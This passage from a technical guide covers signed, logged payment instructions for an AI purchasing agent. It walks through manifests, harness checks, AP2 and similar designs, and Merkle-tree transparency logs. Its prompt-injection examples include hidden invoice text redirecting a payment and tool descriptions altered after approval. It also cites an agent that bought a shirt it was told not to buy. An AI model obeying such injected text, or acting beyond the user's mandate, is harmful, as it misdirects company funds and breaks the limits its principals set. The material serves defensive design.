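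Either way, the company notifies her at every address on file and, for a day, rejects payment orders signed with the new key. The delay gives the real director time to object if someone else made the request.

### Removing someone who leaves

On a person's last day, the keyholders sign a register that omits that person's entry, and an administrator confirms that the harness has loaded it. The administrator then closes the person's account with the identity provider, so they can't get new Sigstore certificates, and takes back any security keys. Someone with the same authority as the person leaving reviews the orders that person signed but the agent has not yet carried out, and either signs them again or cancels them.

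The company should archive the old register. An auditor who asks in March whether a December order was valid needs the register that was in force in December.

### Dealing with a key used after theft

The company can tell a thief's signatures from the owner's only by when they were made. Suppose the director discovers on Wednesday that a security key is missing and last remembers using it at 6 p.m. on Monday.

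1. The company suspends the key immediately and investigates afterwards. NIST points out that leaving a compromised key active usually does more harm than cancelling a good one by mistake. It also lets people report a loss with a single backup factor, such as a password.
2. The company treats every order that arrived after six on Monday as suspect. It goes by the arrival times in the harness's records, not by the dates written in the orders.
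3. It holds the suspect orders that the agent has not carried out and asks the director about each one in person. For payments already made, it calls the bank.
4. It removes the key from the register and enrols a new one.

With Sigstore she has no lasting key to steal, so the thief must have used her account. The company ends all her sessions, resets her login, and searches the certificate log for certificates in her name that she did not request.

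### How many software packages carry signatures

Software publishers have used signing on a large scale for years, and their experience gives some idea of what the purchasing company can expect.

When signing is optional, many publishers skip it. At PyPI, 17% of uploads in 2025 included an attestation, a signed record of the build process that produced the file. Among packages that release new versions regularly, Santos-Grueiro found such records for 51.4% of popular packages on npm, the main store for JavaScript, and 25.9% of randomly chosen ones. Maven Central, a store for Java software, requires a signature on every file, and nearly all the sampled packages there were signed. The purchasing company can also make signing compulsory, since it needs signatures only from its own people.

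There is much less evidence on how many users check. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public code repositories that had turned on a check in pnpm, a program that installs npm packages. The check is off by default and rejects a version with weaker evidence of origin than an earlier version. The count covers one check in one tool, so it does not show what share of users verify anything.

The check sometimes blocks honest releases. It stopped 16 of the 1,000 most popular packages from installing, and 14 of those failures were caused by one security fix that a maintainer had published by hand without the usual record. More than a third of the repositories had exempted some releases from the check, and 290 had exempted whole packages. An exemption for all of axios, a popular JavaScript library, would also have let in a version that an attacker published from its maintainer's stolen account in March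 2026. The purchasing company will face the same pressure to make exceptions the first time the director is travelling without her security key and a supplier needs paying. Exempting that one order would do far less damage than exempting all of the director's orders.

Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 real attacks that used stolen credentials and involved 41 malicious releases. The check would have caught 17 of those releases. The others belonged to packages with no earlier evidence to compare against. Attackers could have got 15 of the 17 through by adding evidence of their own. Waiting one day before installing anything new would have kept out 36 of the 41, because the stores usually removed the malware within hours. The delay works for public packages because many people examine them. Hardly anyone will see a forged payment order, so delaying it protects the company only if someone uses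 the time to check it.

### Malicious packages with valid signatures

In some attacks the signature was genuine. Santos-Grueiro counted 119 malicious versions of 46 npm packages that attackers had published through the projects' own automated release systems, and the check flagged none of them.

The best-documented case is the attack of 11 May 2026 on TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. SLSA (2026), a project that sets security levels for software build systems, describes three steps. The attacker proposed a code change from outside, and a badly configured workflow ran it with the project's own permissions. That code planted files in a cache that the release process later loaded. During the release, the planted code read the login token from memory and used it to publish and sign packages. The attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages, in six minutes according to InfoQ's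 *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). The signed records correctly named TanStack's repository and release process, so the malicious versions would have passed a user's check for the expected origin.

SLSA argues that its stricter Level 3 would have stopped this route, because it requires the build system to isolate builds from one another and from signing credentials. It also mentions a simpler safeguard. Packages had appeared even though both release runs had failed, so an alert on that combination could have exposed the attack within minutes.

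An attack on Red Hat three weeks later is closer to the case of the finance director. Unit 42, the research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that an attacker took over an employee's GitHub account and used it to push code past review. Red Hat's release system then built and signed at least 32 malicious packages. White Cloud Security's *AsyncAPI CI/CD Compromise* (2026) describes how, in July, attackers used the release systems of another project, AsyncAPI, to publish four more malicious packages with valid records.

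Suppose a thief takes over the finance director's login instead. He gets a certificate from Fulcio, signs an order to pay 48,000 euros, and sends it to the purchasing agent. The signature is valid, and the account and provider match the register. Unlike the malware on npm, the order contains no suspicious code for a scanner to find. The limits in the register still apply, so he cannot pay a new bank account on the director's authority alone. The signed record also helps people investigate afterwards. Martin-Jones explains in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* that when attackers compromised the Python package Ultralytics, responders could audit the malicious activity because the project used attestations.

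The director should sign on a device that her AI assistant cannot reach, with a key that requires her touch for every order. If she lets the assistant work in the browser where she is logged in, an attacker who controls it has much the same access as the code planted in TanStack's release process had.

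## Writing and signing an instruction

Now that her key is in the register, the finance director can sign orders, but they need to be precise. If she signed an email that read "please pay the open invoice today", the signature would verify, and the agent would still have to work out which invoice she meant, how much to pay and into which account. An instruction manifest puts these details into named fields that a program can check.

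The director doesn't have to write the manifest herself. She picks the invoice on the company's signing site, the site fills in the fields from the company's records, and her security key signs the result. For the 48,000-euro payment the manifest might look like this, with long values shortened:

```
{
  "type": "payment-order.1",
  "issuer": "employee-1042",
  "agent": "purchasing-agent-01",
  "action": "pay_invoice",
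  "parameters": {
    "supplier": "S-2207",
    "invoice": "INV-8841",
    "account": "DE...17",
    "amount": 4800000,
    "currency": "EUR"
  },
  "limits": { "instalments": false, "delegation": false },
  "issued": "2026-12-03T09:00:00Z",
  "expires": "2026-12-03T17:00:00Z",
  "nonce": "c41f...9e",
  "attachment": { "name": "invoice.pdf", "sha256": "7b02...d5" }
}
```

The signature travels alongside the manifest. Both can go by ordinary email, because anyone who changes the manifest on the way makes the signature invalid. The "nonce" is a random number that the site uses only once. Each field prevents a particular failure:

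| Field | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Type and version | The harness reads an old format under new rules and takes cents for euros |
| Issuer | The harness can't tell whose limits apply, and accepts a payment order that the accounts clerk signed |
| Agent | Someone forwards the order to a subsidiary's agent, which pays the invoice again |
| Action | Someone presents the director's signed order to hold the invoice as an order to pay it |
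| Parameters | A thief or a deceived model fills in a different amount or account |
| Limits | The agent splits the payment or passes the order to another agent |
| Issue time | The harness can't reject orders that are valid for an unreasonably long time |
| Expiry | A thief intercepts the order in December and delivers it in March |
| One-time number | A copy that arrives an hour later triggers a second payment |
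| Attachment hash | Someone swaps the invoice after the director signs |

The parameters include both the supplier and the account number. If the manifest named only the supplier, the harness would look up the account when it paid, and someone could redirect the money by changing the supplier's record after the director signed. A change of bank details needs its own manifest, signed by the head of procurement. That manifest should contain both the old and new account numbers, so that it fails if someone has altered the record in the meantime.

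The manifest format also has to specify the unit of the amount. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a specification for purchases by AI agents, defines amounts as whole numbers in the currency's smallest unit, so 27999 means $279.99. But AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the page that defines the format, gives an example spending limit of 100.50. A program that followed the definition would reject that limit. One that dropped the fraction would allow $1, and one that read the number as dollars would allow $100.50.

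The expiry and the one-time number protect against different kinds of replay. The one-time number stops a second copy of an order the agent has already carried out. It doesn't stop an order that a thief intercepted before it arrived, because the harness has never seen that number, so stopping it depends on the expiry. An expiry alone isn't enough either. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) found that AP2 at that time had signatures and expiry times but did not require a check on whether an authorization had already been used, so a valid one could trigger several payments before it expired. AP2 also did not require a check, at the moment of payment, that the money was going to the intended payee.

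### Canonical encoding

A hash function works on bytes, and programs can write the same content as different bytes. These two lines contain the same amount in the same currency:

```
{"amount":4800000,"currency":"EUR"}
{ "currency": "EUR", "amount": 4800000 }
```

The two lines have different digests because the second has extra spaces and lists the fields in another order. If the signing site wrote the first line and the harness rebuilt the manifest as the second, the harness would reject a genuine order.

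RFC 8785, an internet specification for JSON (the text format of the manifest), solves this by allowing only one way to write any content. It removes the optional spaces, sorts the fields by name and fixes the form of numbers, so that 48000, 48000.0 and 4.8e4 all become 48000. Both lines above become the first line. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) for online shopping requires this encoding for signatures over JSON in its *AP2 Mandates* (2026), which describes how to use AP2 within the protocol.

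The encoding treats numbers the way JavaScript does, which is exact only for whole numbers up to about nine quadrillion. Above that, two neighbouring numbers can become the same text, so a signature for one will also verify for the other. The site should therefore put long invoice and account numbers in quotation marks, which makes them text.

RFC 8785 also leaves text unchanged. A computer can store the "ü" in a supplier called Müller as one character or as a "u" followed by a separate character for the two dots. The two versions look identical on screen but produce different digests. UCP wrongly lists such differences among those the encoding handles. *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) adds a rule that first converts all text to one standard form. The harness can reduce the problem by using supplier numbers instead of names.

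Repeated fields are more dangerous. If a manifest contains "amount" twice, one program may read the first value and another the last, so the checking program could approve 480 euros while the payment program sends 48,000. The harness should reject any manifest with a repeated field.

Some formats, including AP2 for its signed authorizations, sign a string and send that exact string so that the receiver doesn't have to rebuild it. The receiver must then take every value from the string it verified. Nelson's receipts carry such a string alongside the same fields in readable form. The full version of his verification algorithm checks the signature on the string but reads the permitted actions and dates from the readable fields, and it never compares the two. An attacker could keep the genuine string and signature, edit the readable fields, and pass verification. A shorter version in the same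 document rebuilds the string from the fields, which avoids this problem.

### The checks, in order

The harness runs these checks on the order as it arrived, before the model reads it:

```
accept(bytes, signature, file):
  order = parse(bytes)                   or refuse "malformed"
  canonical(order) == bytes              or refuse "wrong encoding"
  order.type == "payment-order.1"        or refuse "unknown type"
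  person = register.find(order.issuer)   or refuse "unknown issuer"
  verify(person.key, bytes, signature)   or refuse "bad signature"
  order.agent == MY_ID                   or refuse "wrong agent"
  order.issued <= now + 5 minutes        or refuse "future date"
  now < order.expires                    or refuse "expired"
  order.expires - order.issued <= 1 day  or refuse "valid too long"
  permits(person, order)                 or refuse "not authorised"
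  account_on_file(order) matches         or refuse "wrong account"
  sha256(file) == attachment hash        or refuse "wrong file"
  first_use(order.issuer, order.nonce)   or refuse "already used"
  store(order)
```

An error in any step counts as a refusal. If the harness can't reach the register, for example, it pays nothing. Nelson requires the same and forbids any setting that overrides a failed check. He also requires a log entry for each refusal, because an agent under attack tends to make unusual requests that are refused.

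The key comes from the register, never from the order. Nelson's full algorithm uses the public key inside the receipt without checking whose it is, so a receipt that a thief had signed with a new key of his own would pass all 15 checks, provided its contents were in order. A company that adopted the design would have to add a step that looks up the key in the register.

The harness records the one-time number last. If it recorded the number before checking the signature, an attacker who learned the number could send a forged order containing it, and the director's real order would then be rejected as a duplicate. The harness must also check whether the number has been used and record it in a single step, or two copies of an order that arrive at the same moment could both pass. It can delete the number once the order has expired, because the expiry check will then reject any copy.

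When the model later generates a call to pay the invoice, the harness fills in the bank request from the stored order and does not send the bank the model's version of the account number.

If the connection drops just after the harness sends the request, the harness can't determine whether the bank has paid. Retrying might pay the supplier twice, and not retrying might leave it unpaid. Many payment systems accept an idempotency key, a label that lets them recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. The harness can use the order's one-time number as this key. If the bank doesn't accept these keys, someone should check the account before the harness tries again.

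### Standing instructions

The payment order carries a single-use number because it authorizes only one action. A standing instruction applies to everything the agent does until someone replaces it, so it needs a version number instead. The company can distribute it through the same update system as the register, so that nobody can bring back last year's version, which lacks the rule about bank details.

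The system prompt contains the agent's general instructions. The manager responsible for the agent and a second person should both sign it, since one changed sentence could affect every payment. Details that change daily, such as the date, should stay outside the signed text so that the company doesn't have to sign it again every day.

A skill file contains instructions for one kind of task, such as matching invoices to orders, and the agent loads it when the task comes up. Many skill files come from outside the company. The author's signature shows where a file came from, but the harness should also require a signature from the employee who reviewed that version. Both signatures need to cover any scripts that come with the file. If the file tells the agent to follow instructions on a web page, the signatures don't cover that page, which can change after the file is signed.

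The model learns what a tool does and what inputs it needs from the tool's description, which the provider supplies when the agent connects and can change at any time. A provider could offer a harmless description, wait for approval, and then add an instruction to copy every invoice to an outside address. Security researchers call this a rug pull. To prevent it, the company stores a hash of the descriptions it has reviewed, and the harness checks the current descriptions against that hash at every connection. If they don't match, the tool stays off until someone reviews the new text. Nelson's receipts can include such a hash.

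The receipts must also include a hash of the agent's standing instructions, so even correcting a typo in the system prompt invalidates every receipt already issued. This hardly matters for an order that lasts eight hours, but an authorization that lasts a year would need a new signature after each edit.

Changes to the model are harder to detect. A receipt can include a hash meant to identify the model, and if the provider updates the model, the default is to stop until the user approves. But Nelson calculates that hash from the model's name, version number, settings and instructions, so a change to the model would go unnoticed if the provider kept the same version number.

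The company can also use a standing instruction to authorize payments, such as one supplier's invoices for a year, up to 200,000 euros in total. AP2 has fields for such limits, including allowed payees, a range for each payment, a total budget and how often the agent may pay. The program that enforces the budget has to keep a running total. If two programs each kept a separate total, the agent could spend the budget twice.

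It is difficult to decide what to permit before seeing the agent work. Nelson suggests a trial run with dummy data that records everything the agent tries to do. The user then approves a list of permissions based on that record. This avoids granting permissions the agent never uses, but someone still has to judge whether the agent should have done everything it did in the trial.

### Published designs

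*Signed-Prompt* (Suo, 2024), one of the earlier methods, replaces a sensitive command in the user's text with a secret nonsense word, such as "toeowx" for "delete", and adjusts the model to act only on the secret word. The word "delete" in an email then has no effect. In small tests with two models, no attack succeeded. One model handled every genuine command correctly, but the other, a small model Suo trained for the purpose, failed on about a quarter of direct commands in other languages.

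Despite its name, the method uses no cryptographic signature. Suo didn't test an attacker who had seen the secret word, and such an attacker could use it. The word also doesn't protect the details of the command. If "pay" had a secret replacement, the director's genuine order would contain it, but a hidden instruction in the invoice could still cause the model to pay another account.

Another early proposal, Encrypted Prompt, moved part of the check out of the model. Somani and Cherukuri (2025) write in *Large Language Models for Cyber Security* that the user's device attaches a block with the current permissions and a public key to each prompt. A server checks the block and carries out the model's actions only if the permissions allow them, which limits what a deceived model can do. But the key protects the permissions and not the wording of the prompt, so someone who copied the block could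 apparently attach it to a different instruction.

In *A2AS*, Neelou, Novikov and colleagues (2025) propose a security framework for agents that puts each message to the model inside a tag showing its source and a short hash. The application can reject a message whose hash is wrong. They compare this to the signed requests that programs send each other, which depend on a secret key. But their description of the hash mentions only the message's origin, content and metadata, and without a secret key, a forger can calculate the correct hash for a forged message.

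In one of the paper's examples, which is close to the purchasing agent's case, an invoice contains hidden text that tells an assistant to replace the supplier's bank account number with the attacker's. The hashes help only with the investigation afterwards. The main protections are denying the assistant permission to schedule payments and requiring a person to confirm bank details. The paper reports no tests of the framework.

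Nelson's delegation receipts use real signatures and address a different risk. The user signs a list of what the agent may do, along with a hash of the instructions the agent's operator has shown them. If the purchasing agent came from an outside vendor, a receipt would let the company detect if the vendor changed those instructions. But the agent runs the checks itself, so a compromised agent could skip them.

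The receipts are a weak defence against replay. The full algorithm checks for earlier use of a receipt only within the same session, so it would accept a copy in a new session until the receipt expired. The manifest's one-time number also protects against reuse in a new session, because the harness keeps one list of used numbers for all sessions.

AP2 has the most developed structure. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a purchase needs two signed authorizations, which it calls mandates. The checkout mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy the goods. The payment mandate shows the payment companies that it may pay for them. If the user is present, the process runs as follows:

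1. The merchant signs the final list of goods and prices.
2. The agent prepares both mandates, each with a hash of the merchant's signed list.
3. A screen that no language model controls shows them to the user, who approves them.
4. The merchant checks the checkout mandate, and the company that supplies the payment credential checks the payment mandate.

The shared hash ties both mandates to the same purchase, so a payment mandate for one order won't work for another. If the user won't be present, they sign "open" mandates in advance that contain limits and the agent's public key. The agent later uses its own key to sign a "closed" mandate for a particular purchase, and the merchant and payment companies check that it stays within the limits.

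In both cases, a company that provides agents may sign on the user's behalf if the merchant and payment companies trust it, but they then have that company's assurance instead of the user's own signature. AP2 also tells agents not to use an open mandate for several purchases at once. Because it treats the agent as a possible attacker, the receiving companies have to enforce this rule themselves.

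The purchasing agent's scheme would benefit from the supplier's signature. If the supplier signed each invoice, including the account number, with a key that the company had enrolled earlier, a thief with access to the supplier's mailbox would also need that key to change the number unnoticed.

In April 2026 Google contributed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, and a working group there is developing it further (FIDO Alliance, 2026). In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) found no complete public deployment to test, so they built their own. So none of these designs was an established standard in late 2026.

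| Design | What the signature or tag covers | Who creates it | Who checks it | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed-Prompt | Nothing; a secret word marks the command | A program on the user's side | The model | Research proposal, 2024 |
| Encrypted Prompt | Permissions | The user's device | A server | Research proposal |
| A2AS | One message | The application | The application | Proposal by security professionals at several companies, 2025 |
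| Delegation receipts | Permissions, dates and a hash of the operator's instructions | The user | The agent | Individual Internet-Draft, expires 15 December 2026 |
| AP2 | One purchase, or limits on future purchases | The user, a trusted provider or the agent | The merchant and payment companies | Published specification under review |

An Internet-Draft is a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards. Anyone may submit one, and submission doesn't imply approval. Nelson works for Authproof, which offers a hosted service based on the design.

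### What a valid signature leaves open

The director may have signed something she wouldn't have agreed to if she had known the facts. AP2's mandates protect a purchase only after someone has signed for it. Aviv and colleagues point out that an attacker can influence what the agent reads before that, such as product listings or messages from other agents, so that the user or agent signs for the wrong purchase. They listed 48 threats to AP2, rated eight of them high in at least one type of set-up, and demonstrated attacks covering all eight.

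The signing page may also mislead her. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill note in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) that a passkey signs data without displaying it. If malicious software changed the page on the director's laptop, she could see the supplier's usual account while her key signed an order for a different one. As with a stolen key, the register would still block an account that wasn't on file.

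Free text can also make it hard to link an agent's actions to the user's request. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a person who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The agent provider, the shop and the payment service may all have accurate records, but nothing in them links the charge to the original task. The article suggests turning the request into precise limits, such as 15 minutes of searching and no purchases, and having the user approve them before the agent starts.

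A signature on an order like "pay Müller once the delivery is complete" proves that the director wrote the sentence, but not whether a delivery with two missing boxes counts as complete. A program can turn the sentence into a manifest for her to sign. If that program is a language model, she needs to check the fields carefully, since the model may have misunderstood her or been influenced by hostile text. Kodathala and colleagues keep the agent's explanations out of the part that the user signs, and Nelson bans ordinary language from the lists of permitted actions. The company can still keep the director's sentence in case of a dispute.

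Some tasks can't be fully specified in fields. If the director asks the agent to negotiate a better price, she can sign a maximum price and a list of permitted actions, but the agent has to use its judgement about the rest.

A signed order also doesn't make the documents it refers to safe. The hash of the invoice shows that the agent has the same file as the director, but she may have seen only the visible text, while the model also reads an instruction in white letters to pay a different account. With the manifest above, that instruction can't redirect the payment, because the harness takes the account from the signed order. If she had instead signed permission to pay any approved supplier up to 200,000 euros in a year, hidden text could influence which suppliers the agent paid, and how much.

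Nelson tries to address this with a list of trusted sources. The verifier rejects an action if the instruction behind it came from a source that isn't on the list, such as a document. This requires a reliable record of which text led to the action, and a model's own account of that is not reliable. The algorithm applies the check only if the request names a source, so an agent could avoid the check by leaving the source out.

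## Recording instructions in a transparency log

A thief who has the finance director's key can sign an order and email it straight to the purchasing agent. The director gets no notice of this, so she may first learn of the order when 48,000 euros are gone. If the harness refuses any order that isn't in an append-only transparency log, the thief has to record the forged order in the log, where the director can see it.

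Certificate Transparency, the best-known system of this kind, followed an attack on website certificates in 2011.

### The DigiNotar breach

When a browser connects to google.com, the site presents a certificate, and the browser accepts it if any certificate authority (CA) it trusts has signed it. DigiNotar was a Dutch CA that browsers trusted. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the final report of an investigation by the security company Fox-IT, describes how an intruder entered DigiNotar's network on 17 June 2011 and issued the first rogue certificate on 10 July. The investigators identified 531 rogue certificates and could not rule out more.

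DigiNotar found 128 of the fraudulent certificates in a routine check on 19 July and revoked them. It revoked others over the next days and believed by the end of the month that it had contained the intrusion. But it had missed a certificate for Google's sites, which attackers used during August to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 people, almost all of them in Iran.

Prins (2011) notes in the interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach "Operation Black Tulip"*, that the certificate's serial number did not appear in DigiNotar's system. The intruder had administrator rights on the servers that issued certificates, and DigiNotar kept its log files on those same servers. Hoogstraaten and colleagues found signs of tampering and concluded that a lack of suspicious entries proved nothing. Google also had no list of certificates to check. The first known public mention of the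 certificate came from a user in Iran, who wrote in a Google forum that Chrome had warned about it.

In *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare credits the breach with motivating Certificate Transparency. CAs now submit their certificates to public logs run by several independent organisations. Many browsers reject a certificate unless there is evidence that at least two logs have accepted it. Website owners can search the logs for certificates that nobody at their site requested.

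The same arrangement works for an agent's orders:

| | Websites | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| What an attacker can do | Get a trusted CA to sign a certificate for someone else's site | Sign an order with the director's key |
| What goes into the log | Every certificate | Every order |
| What refuses unlogged items | The browser | The harness |
| Who looks for forgeries | The site's owner | The director, with a monitoring program |

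*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, a protocol specification by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, says that its mechanism for logging certificates could log any kind of data. It also says that logs don't prevent anyone from issuing a bad certificate, but only ensure that the people it affects can detect it.

### Merkle trees and inclusion proofs

The harness could check that an order is in the log by downloading the whole log, but this becomes slow as the log grows. A Merkle tree makes the check much smaller. The log hashes each order, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash remains, called the root. With eight orders the tree looks like this:

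```
                     root
               /              \
           P                      Q
        /     \                /     \
      A         B            C         D
     / \       / \          / \       / \
   h1   h2   h3   h4      h5   h6   h7   h8
```

Here h1 is the hash of the first order, A is the hash of h1 and h2 together, and P is the hash of A and B together. The operator signs the root and the number of entries, and this signed statement is called a checkpoint.

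Suppose the 48,000-euro order is number six. The log sends the harness an inclusion proof that consists of three hashes, h5, D and P. The harness then does four calculations:

1. It hashes the order to get h6.
2. It hashes h5 and h6 together to get C.
3. It hashes C and D together to get Q.
4. It hashes P and Q together and compares the result with the root in the checkpoint.

If the hashes match, the order is in the tree. The harness can check this without seeing the other seven orders. To pass off a different order, a thief would need to find two inputs with the same hash, which isn't feasible.

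For a log with n entries, a proof needs at most log₂ n hashes, rounded up, so doubling the size of the log adds only one hash. A proof for a log with a million entries needs at most 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at the usual 32 bytes per hash.

Most logs don't contain exactly eight entries or any other power of two. Laurie and colleagues define the tree for any size. Write D[a:b] for the entries from position a up to but not including b, counting from zero, and ‖ for joining two strings. For a single entry d and for a list of n > 1 entries, the root is:

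```
root({d})    = H(0x00 ‖ d)
root(D[0:n]) = H(0x01 ‖ root(D[0:k]) ‖ root(D[k:n]))
```

Here k is the largest power of two smaller than n. Seven entries split into four and three, and the proof for the seventh needs only two hashes. The bytes 0x00 and 0x01 distinguish an entry from a pair of hashes. Without them, someone could present the concatenation of h5 and h6 as an order, because it would hash to C.

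### Consistency proofs

An inclusion proof covers only one checkpoint, so the operator could show the harness an instruction today, delete it tomorrow, and sign a new root without it. A consistency proof shows that a later tree still contains everything in an earlier one, unchanged and in the same order.

Suppose the log had six entries yesterday and has eight today. P is the hash covering the first four entries, C covers the fifth and sixth, and D covers the seventh and eighth. Yesterday's root was the hash of P and C. Today's root is the hash of P and Q, where Q is the hash of C and D. The log sends P, C and D as a consistency proof, and a reader who kept yesterday's checkpoint uses them to recompute and check both roots. If the operator had altered the third entry overnight, today's tree would have a different P, and no single value of P would pass both checks. A consistency proof needs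 at most one more hash than the limit for an inclusion proof, so at most 21 for a million entries.

A simpler log is a chain in which each entry contains the hash of the one before, so any change to an old entry breaks the chain. But a reader has to follow every link between an old order and the latest entry to connect them. Nelson, whose design for delegation receipts requires such a chain, warns that readers can't tell from the chain alone whether the operator has cut off the newest entries or is showing different chains to different readers.

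### Split views and witnesses

A Merkle tree doesn't solve the last of these problems by itself. Suppose a thief bribes the log's operator to keep two trees. The operator shows the harness a tree that contains the forged order and shows the director's monitor one that omits it. Each tree is append-only, so every proof verifies. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest log can evade their checks with such a split view, and that users therefore have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

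*Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) points out that even if a log's operator is honest, someone who steals the log's signing key can show false trees to chosen victims without the operator's knowledge.

The harness and the monitor could catch a split view if they exchanged checkpoints by a route that the operator doesn't control. If no consistency proof can connect two checkpoints, the operator's signatures on both are evidence that it presented a split view. This is practical for a company with one agent but much harder for a public log, whose many users would all have to exchange checkpoints. *Think Global, Act Local* (2020) proposes witnesses for this reason. A witness stores the last checkpoint it countersigned, and countersigns a new one only if the log provides a valid consistency proof between the two. It doesn't have to store the log's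 entries or communicate with other witnesses.

Comparing checkpoints exposes a split view after it has happened. Witnesses can prevent one if the harness and the monitor reject any checkpoint with too few countersignatures. If there are N witnesses and both programs require k countersignatures, two conflicting checkpoints need 2k in total. At least 2k − N witnesses must therefore have signed both, which an honest witness never does. The company is safe from f dishonest witnesses if 2k − N is greater than f. It also wants to keep paying suppliers when f witnesses are offline, so k can be at most N − f. Both conditions can hold only if N is at least 3f + 1. With four witnesses and three required countersignatures, the scheme tolerates one dishonest or offline witness.

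*Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust"* gives the same bound and argues that witnesses make large values of N practical. With more than 3,000 witnesses, even 1,000 working together could not show different histories to different readers. The number matters less if the witnesses aren't independent, because an attacker who takes over one cloud account also controls every witness that runs on it.

Witnesses check only that the log's history hasn't changed, so they will countersign a tree that contains forged orders. The operator can also hide today's entries from the monitor by continuing to send it yesterday's countersigned checkpoint. If witnesses date their countersignatures, the monitor can raise an alarm when the newest one it has received is more than a few minutes old.

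Existing logs can also take the place of dedicated witnesses. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017) suggests that a log regularly submit its signed root to another log run by a different operator, where anyone can look for conflicting roots. This detects a split view, but the harness may act on one before anyone finds the conflict.

### Rekor v2

Rekor is Sigstore's log of signatures, and the director would use it if she signed orders with a short-lived Sigstore certificate. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* announced a redesigned version in October 2025. The new log batches requests, so it takes a few seconds to respond, and each response comes with an inclusion proof. It stores the tree in fixed pieces called tiles, which ordinary web caches can serve cheaply.

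Batching also lets witnesses countersign one checkpoint for many entries. According to the announcement, Rekor v2 would get built-in witnessing "soon", so the log did not have it at launch. A company that depends on witnesses should confirm that a log's checkpoints carry countersignatures before using the log.

Sigstore first planned to make v2 the default for its public service, but later said that v1 would remain the default for the foreseeable future. Moving to v2 would break some existing software, as would the coming move to signatures that resist quantum computers, so the project may make both changes together. v2 is in production for anyone who chooses it.

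Two of its changes would affect the purchasing company. The log no longer supplies a signed time with each proof, so the signing program has to get one from a separate timestamp service. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing*, which documents a project that has adopted v2, describes software that rejects any v2 configuration without such a service. Sigstore also plans to replace its v2 logs periodically, and each new log will have a different address. If the company moved to the next log but a monitor kept watching the 2025 one, the monitor would miss any forged orders recorded in the new log.

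### SCITT

Certificate Transparency covers one kind of signed statement. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, set out a general version known as SCITT, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published as a proposed standard in June 2026. For the director's order it would work like this:

1. The director signs the order, with a header that names her as the issuer.
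2. The log service checks her signature and applies its registration policy, the rules for what it accepts.
3. The service adds the order to the log.
4. It returns a receipt, which is a signed inclusion proof.
5. The signing site attaches the receipt to the order, and the harness can check it without contacting the service.

In Certificate Transparency, a log can respond to a submission with a signed timestamp, which is a promise to include the certificate. Anyone can later request proof that the certificate was included. A SCITT service must register a statement before it releases the receipt. The harness should require registration first for payments, because otherwise it might discover that an instruction was never logged only after the money had been sent.

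The registration policy is an entry in the log, so an auditor can repeat each decision under the rules that applied at the time. The purchasing company could set a policy to accept orders only from people in its register. That would stop strangers from flooding the log with false entries in the director's name.

Birkholz and colleagues limit their examples to software supply chains but say that the components have wider uses. Their standard requires a log to show everyone the same history but lets whoever builds it choose the method, so a SCITT receipt doesn't guarantee that the log has witnesses. A receipt also doesn't show that a statement is true. If a thief with access to the supplier's mailbox has given the director a false account number, the log will still record her order to pay it.

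### Logs of who holds which key

Key transparency applies the same kind of log to the list of names and public keys, so the director could notice if a thief registered a key under her name. *Right to History* (2026) gives CONIKS as an example of key transparency and proposes a log of agents' actions.

An inclusion proof for the director's key shows that it was once in the log, but not that it is still current or that she has no other keys. A directory with millions of names needs further kinds of proof for this, but the company's register has only a handful of entries, so the company can log every complete version and have the harness reject any version without a receipt. The director's monitor reads each version and alerts her to a key she didn't enrol or a change in her limits. Nelson also recommends logging key changes. These are rare, so the director is likely to take an alert about one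 seriously.

### A log for the purchasing agent's orders

Nelson's draft is the closest published design for agents. The user's signed receipt goes into the log first, and Nelson forbids any action by the agent until the inclusion proof has arrived. His own implementation was still an early prototype in June 2026. The purchasing company could apply the rule in its harness, without putting confidential orders in the log:

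1. The signing site fills in the manifest and generates a salt, which is a long random number.
2. It hashes the salt and the manifest together, and the director's security key signs this salted hash.
3. The site sends the log her employee number, the salted hash and the signature. The log checks the signature with her public key from the register and adds the entry.
4. Once enough witnesses have countersigned a checkpoint that covers the entry, the log returns a receipt.
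5. The site sends the manifest, salt, signature and receipt to the purchasing agent's mailbox, and keeps a copy for the director's monitor.

The harness verifies the signature over the salted hash, makes the other checks on the manifest as before, and adds these before it records the one-time number:

```
entry = (order.issuer, sha256(salt + bytes), signature)

log_signature(checkpoint) is valid    or refuse "unknown log"
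witnesses(checkpoint) >= 3            or refuse "too few witnesses"
included(entry, proof, checkpoint)    or refuse "not in log"
```

Without the salt, a competitor who suspected that the company had paid a certain invoice could fill in a manifest, hash it, and look for the hash in the log. A long, secret one-time number in the manifest would also prevent this, but a separate salt protects the order even if someone later shortens that number. Birkholz and colleagues also allow an issuer to sign a hash when the content is too sensitive to send to the log.

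The employee number has to stay readable so that the monitor can tell which entries concern the director. The harness takes this number from the manifest when it rebuilds the entry. If it instead accepted any entry with the right hash, a thief could log a forgery under the accounts clerk's number, and the director's monitor would ignore it. Nelson's log entries identify the submitter by a hash of the public key, so a monitor that searched for the director's key would miss an order in her name under a different key.

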